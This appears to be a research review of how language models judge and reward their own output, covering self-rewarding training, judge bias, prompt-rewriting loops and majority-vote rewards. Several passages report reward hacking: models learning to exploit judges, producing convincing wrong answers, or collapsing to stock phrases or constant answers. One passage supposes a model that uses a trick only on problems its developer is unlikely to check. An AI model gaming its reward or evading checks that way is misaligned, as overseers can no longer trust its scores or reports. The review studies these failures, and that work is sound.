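The judge may be biased towards scoring a revision higher because the revision follows its own request for a change. In one GPT-3.5 sequence that Pan and colleagues print in full, the judge gave the original essay 5 for detail, and its feedback cited a lack of vivid sensory description. The first revision mostly reworded the same scenes, but the judge raised the score to 8, with praise for the sensory description.

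Later in the same sequence, the third revision repeated the second almost word for word, and the mark for detail dropped from 9 to 7. An expectation of improvement would not explain the drop, so the marks also vary for other reasons.

The results from the four history settings are also hard to explain by expectation, because the judge saw at least one earlier round in every setting and so should have expected improvement in all of them. The pattern fits Pan and colleagues' explanation better, but with 23 essays per setting it is weak evidence. A gap can be statistically significant in one setting and not in another even if it is almost the same size in both. A better test would be to show the judge its own advice followed by the unchanged essay. If the mark still rose, expectation would be enough to explain the rise.

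*BiasScope* (2026) defines a related effect, *refinement-aware bias*, as rating the same text differently when a label describes it as revised or improved. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that refined answers may get higher scores even when their content is not much better, but notes that research on the effect is limited.

The judge's earlier marks might also influence its later ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts of fair to good quality. In some prompts they added a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. The note lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

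So low earlier scores pull later ones down, whereas the essay marks rose. High earlier scores might pull later ones up and keep them high, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test this. In a test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score also fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.8, when the prompt described the text as a revision without giving an earlier score. This suggests that the word "revision" alone would not have raised the essay marks.

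A judge can also repeat a wrong verdict because the prompt includes that verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a set of 222 business messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors without the old label in the prompt, but only 11.3% with it.

### When only higher scores survive

A judge's scores can also rise when it has no record of earlier rounds. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop in which the model judged only the latest text. Six models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English and revised the translations for up to ten rounds. Each model scored its own translations from −25 to 0, deducting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

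Xu and colleagues calculate

bias = average of (the model's score − true quality).

They call this self-bias, but it measures score inflation, not self-preference. For true quality they mostly used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference version. They also had a graduate student mark 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth, for three models:

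| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 scored three successive versions of a sentence at −11, −10 and 0, while the human scores were −11, −12 and −11.

Xu and colleagues attribute the growth to models mistaking their revisions for improvements, but chance could also produce much of it. The loop ran for ten rounds and kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The score could therefore never fall, and a translation that the model overrated by chance was likely to stay, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

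If the original and all ten revisions were equally good, and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points (less than the penalty for one major error), the highest of the eleven scores would exceed the first by about 6.3 points on average. GPT-4's bias grew by a similar amount, 6.5. The real errors were probably not independent, since successive versions resemble one another, so this rough calculation shows only that luck could explain a rise of that size.

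Another of their experiments supports this reading because it involves selection but no revision. Llama 2 7B wrote several independent translations of each sentence, and the researchers kept the one the model itself scored highest. Its bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

Luck does not fully explain the rising scores, because models also overrated their output when no selection took place. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase translations from a separate system. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models judged them to be better. This fits the idea that judges favour familiar text, although a model might also overrate the smoother wording of a paraphrase regardless of who wrote it.

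Some revisions did help. When the task was to include about 30 given concepts in a text, GPT-3.5 used all of them in about 2% of its first drafts and in about 20% by the fifth round. Its own estimate of its success rose faster, so the score was inflated even though quality was improving. On an automatic measure, the revised translations also became more fluent and easier to understand, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Similarly, in the essay experiment, grammar kept improving but the other qualities did not.

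BLEURT scores rose steadily when Xu and colleagues gave the generator accurate feedback from outside. A separate model with access to a reference translation identified where the errors were and how serious they were, without supplying the correct wording. Developers usually lack such reference translations, just as they usually lack the known answers used in the reasoning tests.

### Are newer models less affected?

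Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. The older results offer some hope that stronger models inflate their scores less. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the essays. In translation, the largest Llama 2 model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller models' bias kept growing.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that newer judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are still sensitive to what they have read before. Claude's average changed more than any other tested model's, including much smaller ones, so a more capable judge is not necessarily less affected. Recent evidence that scores can rise without better answers also comes from loops that update the model's weights, as in Zhou's mathematics experiment, but those loops optimize much harder for the judge's score.

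### Loops that rewrite the instruction

Some loops revise the model's standing instruction instead of a single answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops and is the source of the earlier production example, in which a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. Most of the loops reviewed contracts and other legal documents, and all used models from one family released in 2026. In the main design, one model diagnoses failures, a second rewrites the instruction and a third reviews the rewrite. A program then tests the new instruction on a set of cases and keeps it unless the pass rate falls.

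The judge in that case compared the model's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. According to Wahi, the earlier rewrites had given no sign of this weakness. The loop still exploited it, because copying the terms raised the score more easily than finding more defects did. The test sets in which explanations were scored this way each had fewer than 20 cases, so the reported jump in the pass rate may come from only about ten explanations.

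Here the explanations themselves contained the wording that misled the judge, so judging each one afresh would not have prevented this. In the essay experiment, the inflation came from what the judge had read earlier, and it disappeared without that history.

The loops also responded to errors unrelated to a judge's preferences. In one case, a data-processing fault had marked some correct findings as mistakes, so the loop deleted valid rules from the instruction. In an early prototype, the loop rewrote the judge's own instruction, and one version stopped the judge from producing usable scores. The program filled in a middling score each time. The loop selected this broken version because the filled-in scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own had been.

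The reviewing model was a weak safeguard. Over about fifty rounds, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had the reviewer's approval and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer is given only the text of an instruction and cannot tell how another model will act on it. People also have trouble predicting this. Wahi points out in the later framework paper that anyone can read a changed instruction and undo it, but even a small change can have effects that are hard to foresee.

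The review process could itself steer rewrites toward whatever the reviewer accepts. After a rejection, the rewriting model gets up to three attempts, with the earlier objections still in its input. Wahi acknowledges that a version accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to that reviewer.

Rewriting the instruction did sometimes seem to help. In the largest test, the loop used 81 cases to improve the instruction and held out another 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 on the second, which Wahi considers unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and Wahi says that rerunning an unchanged test could shift the result by one case.

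## Training a model on its own verdicts

When a model trains on its own verdicts, its mistakes as a judge can affect everything it writes afterwards, including later verdicts. Experiments with this kind of training have produced both large gains and collapses, sometimes in the same run.

### The original loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B, which had been trained only to continue text. They trained it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A version of the model wrote these example grades, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters.

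Each round of the loop then had five steps:

1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones. In the main experiments a separate, fixed model did this.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary between attempts, so it grades every answer three times and a program takes the average.
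4. The program pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one and discards the pair if they tie.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

The researchers ran two rounds:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length, in characters | Agreement with human rankings when judging |
|---|---|---|---|
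| Before the loop | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round (3,964 pairs) | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds (6,942 new pairs) | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Language models often favour longer answers when they judge, so the model may have learned to write longer answers because its own judgments favoured them, and GPT-4 may then have preferred those answers for the same reason. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed and leave open whether their method can lead to reward hacking.

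They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. Like GPT-4, they judged that each round had improved the model. This is useful support, but the sample is small, and raters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still prefer the longer one.

Tests with known answers showed no such improvement. Over the two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. It also fell on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 57.5% to 53.1%, and stayed at about 69% on MMLU. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change, because their training prompts had little to do with the skills in these tests. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

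The idea that the judge would improve along with the generator, giving each round better training data than the last, attracted the most interest. The table shows judging improving by only 3 points over two rounds. Training on examples of grading, which relied on human rankings, had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the judge directly by giving one model three roles. The model answers a prompt, judges its answers, and acts as a *meta-judge*, which reads two judgments of the same answer and decides which one applies the rubric more accurately. The winning and losing judgments form a preference pair, as two answers do, and DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

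The experiment began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer eleven times. To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers treated all answers with scores near the top as equally good and picked the shortest as the winner. They picked the longest answer with a score near the bottom as the loser.

After four rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, now adjusted for length, had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. The original self-rewarding loop, with the same length control but no training of the judge, reached 35.5%. So the gains that Yuan and colleagues reported do not depend on longer answers, at least when GPT-4 is the judge. The benefit of training the judge is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the model scored 29.1% with that training and 27.3% without it, and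 the margins of error overlapped.

Training the judge also raised the scores it gave. The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round. Each such choice trains the judge to give higher scores, and nothing outside the model corrects this. Over two rounds, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The answers it scored all came from the original Llama 3 model, so the rise cannot be due to better answers.

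As scores bunch near the scale's maximum of 5, the judge has less room to separate a good answer from a better one, and more pairs tie. A uniform rise would have done little harm, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. The trained judge began to award scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric asks for whole points, and this restored some of the lost detail. The meta-judge also developed a strong preference for whichever judgment came first when two judgments gave the same score. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round and trained only the generator in the last two rounds.

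The win rate after one round was lower when the researchers chose the pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a separate and larger reward model, than when they used the model's own verdicts (24.6% compared with 27.9%). They suspect that Starling favours long answers.

Developers have long since replaced the models in both papers. Neither paper's results can show whether the answers became more correct or only more appealing. An experiment to test this needs questions with known answers that are kept out of both judging and training.

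### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Zhou ran such an experiment in 2026 with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return a final answer with a brief trace of its working. This was meant to keep accuracy low, to imitate a model working at the limit of its ability. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected.

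Over three runs, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between them widened from 0.507 to 0.735.

The size of the gap depends on accuracy and on two kinds of error. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate combines the correct and the wrong answers that the judge accepts:

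pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides leaves the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

Before training, accuracy was 0.209 and the false-positive rate was 0.651. The judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers, so the false-negative rate was 0.036. The formula gives

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507,

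and adding back the accuracy of 0.209 gives the measured pass rate of 0.716.

The untrained judge would therefore accept about 201 correct answers and 515 wrong ones out of every 1,000. More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before any training. The verdicts were still somewhat informative, since about 28% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 3% of rejected ones. But if the training questions resembled the test questions, nearly three-quarters of the answers that DPO reinforced were wrong.

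Training removed most of the judge's remaining ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In the run with the least inflation, the false-positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while the judge's acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers therefore fell from 31 percentage points to about 6.

Either a more lenient judge or more persuasive answers could produce this result, because training changes the model in both roles. Zhou separated the two by having a frozen copy of the original judge assess the new answers on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 89% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. Panels of judges from several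 companies still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the original model accepted almost none when it had to commit to its own answer first.

### What the control shows

Zhou repeated the DPO training on the same data but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The gap then moved by less than 0.01, whereas training on verdicts raised the judge's pass rate by 0.14 in this comparison. The inflation therefore came from the verdicts rather than from DPO.

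Accuracy stayed flat with training on verdicts, but even the control's perfect rewards raised it by only about 3 points. A model that isn't allowed to reason has little room to improve on these problems in two short rounds, so it missed at most a small gain by training on its own verdicts. The experiment clearly shows that a score can rise without better answers, but it provides much less evidence about how far self-judging holds a model back when the model could learn to give better answers.

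The effect did not appear every time. When Zhou reran the loop with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs, by 0.16 to 0.21, with no significant change in accuracy. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B because that model was a stricter judge from the start, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and none of its models has more than 14 billion parameters. The judge's replies were also limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room to check a solution.

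### Why reasoning aloud shrinks the gap

A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but for any given set of answers it is simple arithmetic and no experiment could break it. What an experiment can show is how close training comes to the ceiling:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
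|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

When the 4B model reasoned aloud before answering, the gap shrank from 0.735 to 0.086. Most of the drop came from higher accuracy, which left the judge fewer wrong answers to accept. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 0.906, the gap would still have dropped to about 0.15. The judge also improved, but it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at the small gap could miss how unreliable the verdicts were on those questions. The comparison is approximate because the result with reasoning comes from a single run on a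 different set of test questions.

Current models usually reason before they answer and solve nearly all grade-school problems, so the result without reasoning is relevant to them only if it carries over to tasks they mostly fail. Zhou's programming test is better evidence of whether it does, because the model was free to reason. Qwen3-1.7B solved 30% of recent programming problems and accepted 45% of its wrong programs, which gives a substantial gap of 0.275 before any training, though only about half the starting gap in the mathematics experiment.

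### The same inflation without training

Selection alone can widen the gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and choose among them with its own verdicts. Hidden tests then ran the chosen programs:

| Programs to choose from | Gap between the judge's pass rate and the tests' | Share of chosen programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.59 | 29% |

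In the bell-curve model of best-of-N, choosing from more samples inflates the score but also improves the winner. Here the winners barely improved. A likely reason is that the errors cluster by problem. If a problem is too hard for the model, all 16 programs are wrong, and the problem counts as solved if the judge accepts any of them. Sampling more programs for such a problem makes a false acceptance more likely, but the extra programs are very unlikely to include a correct one.

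Ministral 3 8B judged its own answers to a set of competition mathematics problems and reached a gap of 0.35 with 16 samples. This figure is less reliable because about a third of the model's outputs contained no readable final answer. A smaller gap remained when Zhou excluded those outputs.

The wording of the judge's prompt could affect its verdicts more than the programs did. Llama 3.1 8B judged the same set of programs under a strict instruction and a lenient one. Its pass rate for the chosen programs was 11 percentage points below their true success rate with the strict instruction and 72 points above it with the lenient one.

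### Large gains, then collapse

Training on verdicts can also produce large real gains, on the same test and with a model of the same size. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, always using the current version of the model as the judge. The model wrote six solutions to each problem. Each solution's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?", and an update made solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

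Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in a comparison run that rewarded known correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge made little difference.

Zhou's model started at a similarly low accuracy and did not improve. The main difference is probably that Rentschler and Roberts let their model write out its reasoning. The comparison run confirms that their model was capable of the skills needed for 90% accuracy, and the verdicts only had to favour solutions that used them. Zhou's control shows that his model had little to gain from any reward. Low starting accuracy therefore leaves room for a large gap, but it doesn't determine whether training will produce correct answers or convincing wrong ones.

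Rentschler and Roberts then continued the training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and in others the model declared it "the only logical conclusion". The researchers compare this to *acquiescence bias*, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question suggests. Replacing the single judge with the average of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

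This sequence matches Wahi's worked example, in which moderate selection produced better answers but extreme selection favored answers the judge had overrated. Early in training, the model could raise its reward most easily by solving more problems. Once it solved nearly all of them, it could raise its reward further only by changing the wording of its answers.

Stopping early avoids the collapse, but a developer can't tell from the reward when to stop, and so needs some known answers to monitor accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts found that using a few known answers in training can also prevent the collapse. For a fraction of the problems, they added the correct answer to the judge's prompt before the usual question. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined slightly but did not collapse when only 1% did.

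They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward is another possible explanation, which they did not test. If a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99%, the reward rises by only 0.04. If the judge can see that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 1%, the reward is 4.6 lower than at 99%. One such loss outweighs about 110 of the small gains, so checking one problem in a hundred could be enough to stop the phrase from raising the average reward. If so, a reward that counted only acceptances and rejections might need many more known answers.

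The repair has so far worked on one small model and one easy mathematics test. Checking some problems against known answers may stop the model from using a trick on the rest only if the same trick would work on both. A model that could tell which problems the developer was likely to check might learn to use the trick only on the others.

Some recent methods keep a check on correctness for every question and use the verdict as a supplement. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, adds two terms:

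total reward = reward for a correct outcome + α × share of comparisons won,

where the model itself compares its lines of reasoning and α sets how much those comparisons count. The verdicts help to rank solutions that reach the same result, while the first term keeps accuracy in the reward. This limits the damage a bad verdict can do, but it requires a known outcome for every training question.

A verdict can also reward logical reasoning, which an answer check misses. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the generator's prompt during training and replaced it with a random one in the test. Models rewarded for correct answers often defended the random answer, whether a program or the judge had decided what was correct. A model trained with a judge that assessed whether the solution led logically from the question to its answer mostly ignored the random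 answer and solved over 80% of the problems.

### Where the verdicts stayed reliable

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The judge received the problem and the proposed answer but not the accompanying explanation, so the explanation could not influence its verdict.

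The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 19 as (7 × 3) − 2. Finding such an expression requires a search, but checking it takes only a few steps of arithmetic, so the generation-verification gap should be wide. Training on the judge's verdicts improved performance by about 20%, as much as training with a program that checked the arithmetic.

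This result depended on the judge's prompt. Simonds and colleagues tried four, and the model learned to exploit three of them. The judge then accepted more and more wrong answers, and performance suffered. The judge's verdicts stayed in line with the program's checks only under the most explicit prompt. The researchers had revised the prompt repeatedly to reduce false positives, which they could measure because Countdown has an exact check. A developer without such a check would see the reward rise under all four prompts and could not easily tell which to trust. Yuan and colleagues had also found that their judge was sensitive to its instructions. Before it had trained on examples of grading, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under their rubric and 26.6% under another five-point scale.

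On simple calculus problems, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones, but the model still improved steadily. Training moves in a useful direction as long as verdicts are right more often than wrong and the model doesn't learn to trigger the judge's errors reliably. The share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted rose gradually during training, which is consistent with the model beginning to learn this.

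Simonds and colleagues then had the model write its own practice problems, as well as solve them and judge the solutions. On the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest, it scored 43%, which they describe as an 8% improvement over the original model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point difference means little. The model eventually stopped improving, and the researchers suspect that the frozen judge had reached its limit.

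A judge does not have to be better at a task than the model it trains. When GPT-4o judged a different 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 50% on the exam, that model improved to 67%. GPT-4o was also much harder to exploit than the small judges, whatever the prompt. Simonds and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign for stronger models, but note that stronger generators may also get better at exploiting judges. None of their experiments trained a strong model on its own verdicts, which is the case that matters most for current systems.

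In the two calculus experiments and Countdown, a judge can verify the answer with a short calculation, which it can't do for essays or advice. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) extends self-judging to medical conversations by having the model grade its own answers against detailed criteria. It reports training that uses fewer resources and better performance on hard tasks. But its evidence comes only from HealthBench, where people wrote the criteria, so the model did not have to decide what a good answer should contain.

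Tasks with delayed consequences seem harder to judge. In *S3Gym* (2026), agents play games and score their own actions, and the scores influence which experiences they later train on. In chess, where the value of a move depends on the opponent's replies, the agents' judgments of whether a move had paid off matched the game's own signal about as often as chance. Across the tests, agents that judged more accurately did not improve more, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.23). The researchers conclude that an agent must also turn its verdicts into reusable rules and strategies.

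## Training a model on agreement among its own answers

A model can supply its own reward without judging its answers. It answers the same question many times, and a program rewards each solution whose final answer matches the most common one. Reinforcement learning usually samples many solutions per question anyway, so this adds almost no computation. No judge reads the solutions, so persuasive wording can't raise the reward. But the reward still comes from the model's own output and can rise while accuracy falls.

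The majority-vote reward is 1 when an answer matches the model's most common answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, the most common answer doesn't need more than half the votes. The method requires final answers that a program can compare, so most experiments use mathematics or science problems.

### In what sense agreement is a judgment

The program never checks whether a solution is sound. Agreement is still evidence of correctness if the model's mistakes scatter over many wrong answers while its correct solutions all end in the same place. *Label-free steering* (2026) states the condition exactly. Let Δ be the probability that the model gives the right answer minus the probability of its most likely wrong answer. If Δ is positive, the chance that a vote among G independent samples picks a wrong answer is at most

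(K − 1) × exp(−G × Δ² ÷ 2),

where K is the number of possible answers. With five possible answers and a Δ of 0.5, the limit is about 7% for 32 samples and 0.13% for 64.

If Δ is negative, more samples make the vote settle more reliably on a wrong answer. The vote therefore measures which answer is most probable under the model, and it is a reliable test of correctness only where that answer is right. In terms of the generation-verification gap, voting helps when the most common answer is right more often than a single sample.

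Other methods reward confidence. The *self-certainty* reward measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next word fragments were from being equal, averaged over the steps of its response (the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution). Related methods reward low entropy. Both kinds of reward are high when the probability is concentrated on a few options. They don't require a short final answer, but they can reward wrong answers that the model is confident in.

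### One update

Suppose the model writes 32 solutions to a problem. Twenty end in the same wrong answer, eight in the right one and four in other answers. The wrong answer wins the vote, so the average reward is 20 ÷ 32 = 0.625. The update depends on each solution's *advantage*, which is its reward minus this average:

| Final answer | Solutions | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with the known answer |
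|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 20 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Right answer | 8 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| Other answers | 4 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

An update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. On its own, this update would make the wrong answer more likely and give it more votes next time. Some methods instead compare each solution with the average of the other 31, which changes the majority-vote advantages slightly, to +0.387 and −0.645.

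Once all 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the problem no longer affects the weights, even if the answer is wrong.

### Early gains, then one answer to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed this kind of training over a long run. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the vote among each problem's solutions determined the reward. They trained the model separately on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past years of the AIME competition, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They compared each run with one that used the known answers, and tested both on competition problems outside the training sets.

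At its peak, training on majority-vote answers roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three collections. On MATH and AIME, it matched training on known answers. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with known answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the level that training on known answers eventually reached.

After that, accuracy on DAPO collapsed while the comparison run kept improving. The reward jumped at the same moment, as did the model's distance from its starting point. By step 1,200 the model answered every prompt with a few incoherent fragments and a final answer of 1. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1. (There are eight.)

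The maximum reward is 1, and a model that gives the same answer to every problem always earns it because its answers always agree. A model that solved every problem correctly would also earn the maximum, as would one that gave a different fixed wrong answer to each problem. Training can therefore end at whichever of these behaviors is easiest to reach.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that the constant answer is easier to reach when the problems are hard. The arithmetic of the vote suggests one reason, which they did not test. On a hard problem, the answers may be so scattered that 1 wins with three votes out of 32. The average reward is then 0.094, so each of those three solutions gets an advantage of +0.906, more than twice that of the winners in the earlier example. A small number like 1 could win this way on many unrelated problems, and each win would make the model more likely to give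 that answer again.

### What delayed the collapse

The difficulty of the problems affected whether accuracy collapsed. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy did not collapse over three passes through the data, and it reached about the same level as training on the whole set with known answers. They could identify the easy problems without those answers by measuring how strongly the original model's solutions agreed. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. They think accuracy could still collapse with longer training. Even on MATH, it collapsed after more than two passes.

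They also tried taking all the votes from the original model before training began. Training was then stable and about as accurate, because the model could no longer shift the target towards a constant answer as it changed. Stopping training early also worked, and known answers for 1% of the problems were enough to find a good stopping point.

Training on a small set of problems seems less likely to cause collapse. In *test-time training*, the model trains on the test questions without their answers. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they did this with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer, the reward approached 1, and the updates shrank before the model could learn a shortcut that worked on all problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse, and that training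 can improve reasoning even when the majority votes are wrong.

But training on a small set of problems does not always prevent collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller model without specialized training in mathematics, on the AIME problems from 2025. Nearly all of its votes were wrong from the start, and during training the agreement among its answers rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

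### Sound working, then a final answer of 0

A model can still reason correctly after its final answers collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model was given a problem about preparing a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. It correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every sampled solution ended in 0, so each matched the majority and earned the full reward.

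The vote counts only final answers, so the model lost no reward when its answer contradicted its working. A judge that read the whole solution could at least detect the contradiction. Accuracy can also understate what a collapsed model can still work out, because its working may be correct even when its final answer is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues tried the reward on several models, with 1,024 training problems each. Only the models already specialized in mathematics improved with majority voting. The standard instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B failed. The untuned version did improve with majority voting when the researchers first trained it on worked reasoning, and it improved more when they also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The researchers attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. Self-certainty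 rewards led to collapse in every setting. The specialized 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 200 steps of training on mathematics.

### The self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability to the model's confident mistakes. If most solutions share an error, the vote rewards it. The update then makes the error more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

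They measure the problem in three ways. The worked update had 32 solutions to one problem. If the model also solves a second problem correctly all 32 times, the two problems together have 40 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. The vote rewards 20 of the wrong solutions and does not reward eight of the right ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward noise: average difference from the true reward | 28 ÷ 64 | 0.44 |
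| Self-feedback: 1 minus the average difference from the reward the model's own votes would give | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Skew: wrongly withheld rewards per wrongly given one, minus the ratio that random errors would produce | 8 ÷ 20 − 40 ÷ 24 | −1.27 |

Self-feedback is always 1 for a plain majority vote because the model's own votes are the reward. A negative skew means the errors favour wrong solutions more than random errors would.

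Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the rewards in controlled ways. More noise in the rewards slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong solutions did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones. Stronger self-feedback helped when the model's majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In ordinary majority-vote training on the same problems, noise built up and the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong solutions.

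Their remedy is to pool the votes of several models, by default two, so that one model's confident mistake needs support from the other to win. Each model trains on different questions to keep their errors from converging. The reward blends two rules according to how confident the pooled vote is. The winning answer gets nearly all the credit when the vote is confident, but when it is doubtful, credit follows each answer's share of the votes more closely, so a right answer in the minority still earns something. The method also leaves out some of the solutions most likely to be over-rewarded. After training, it merges the models' weights into a single network.

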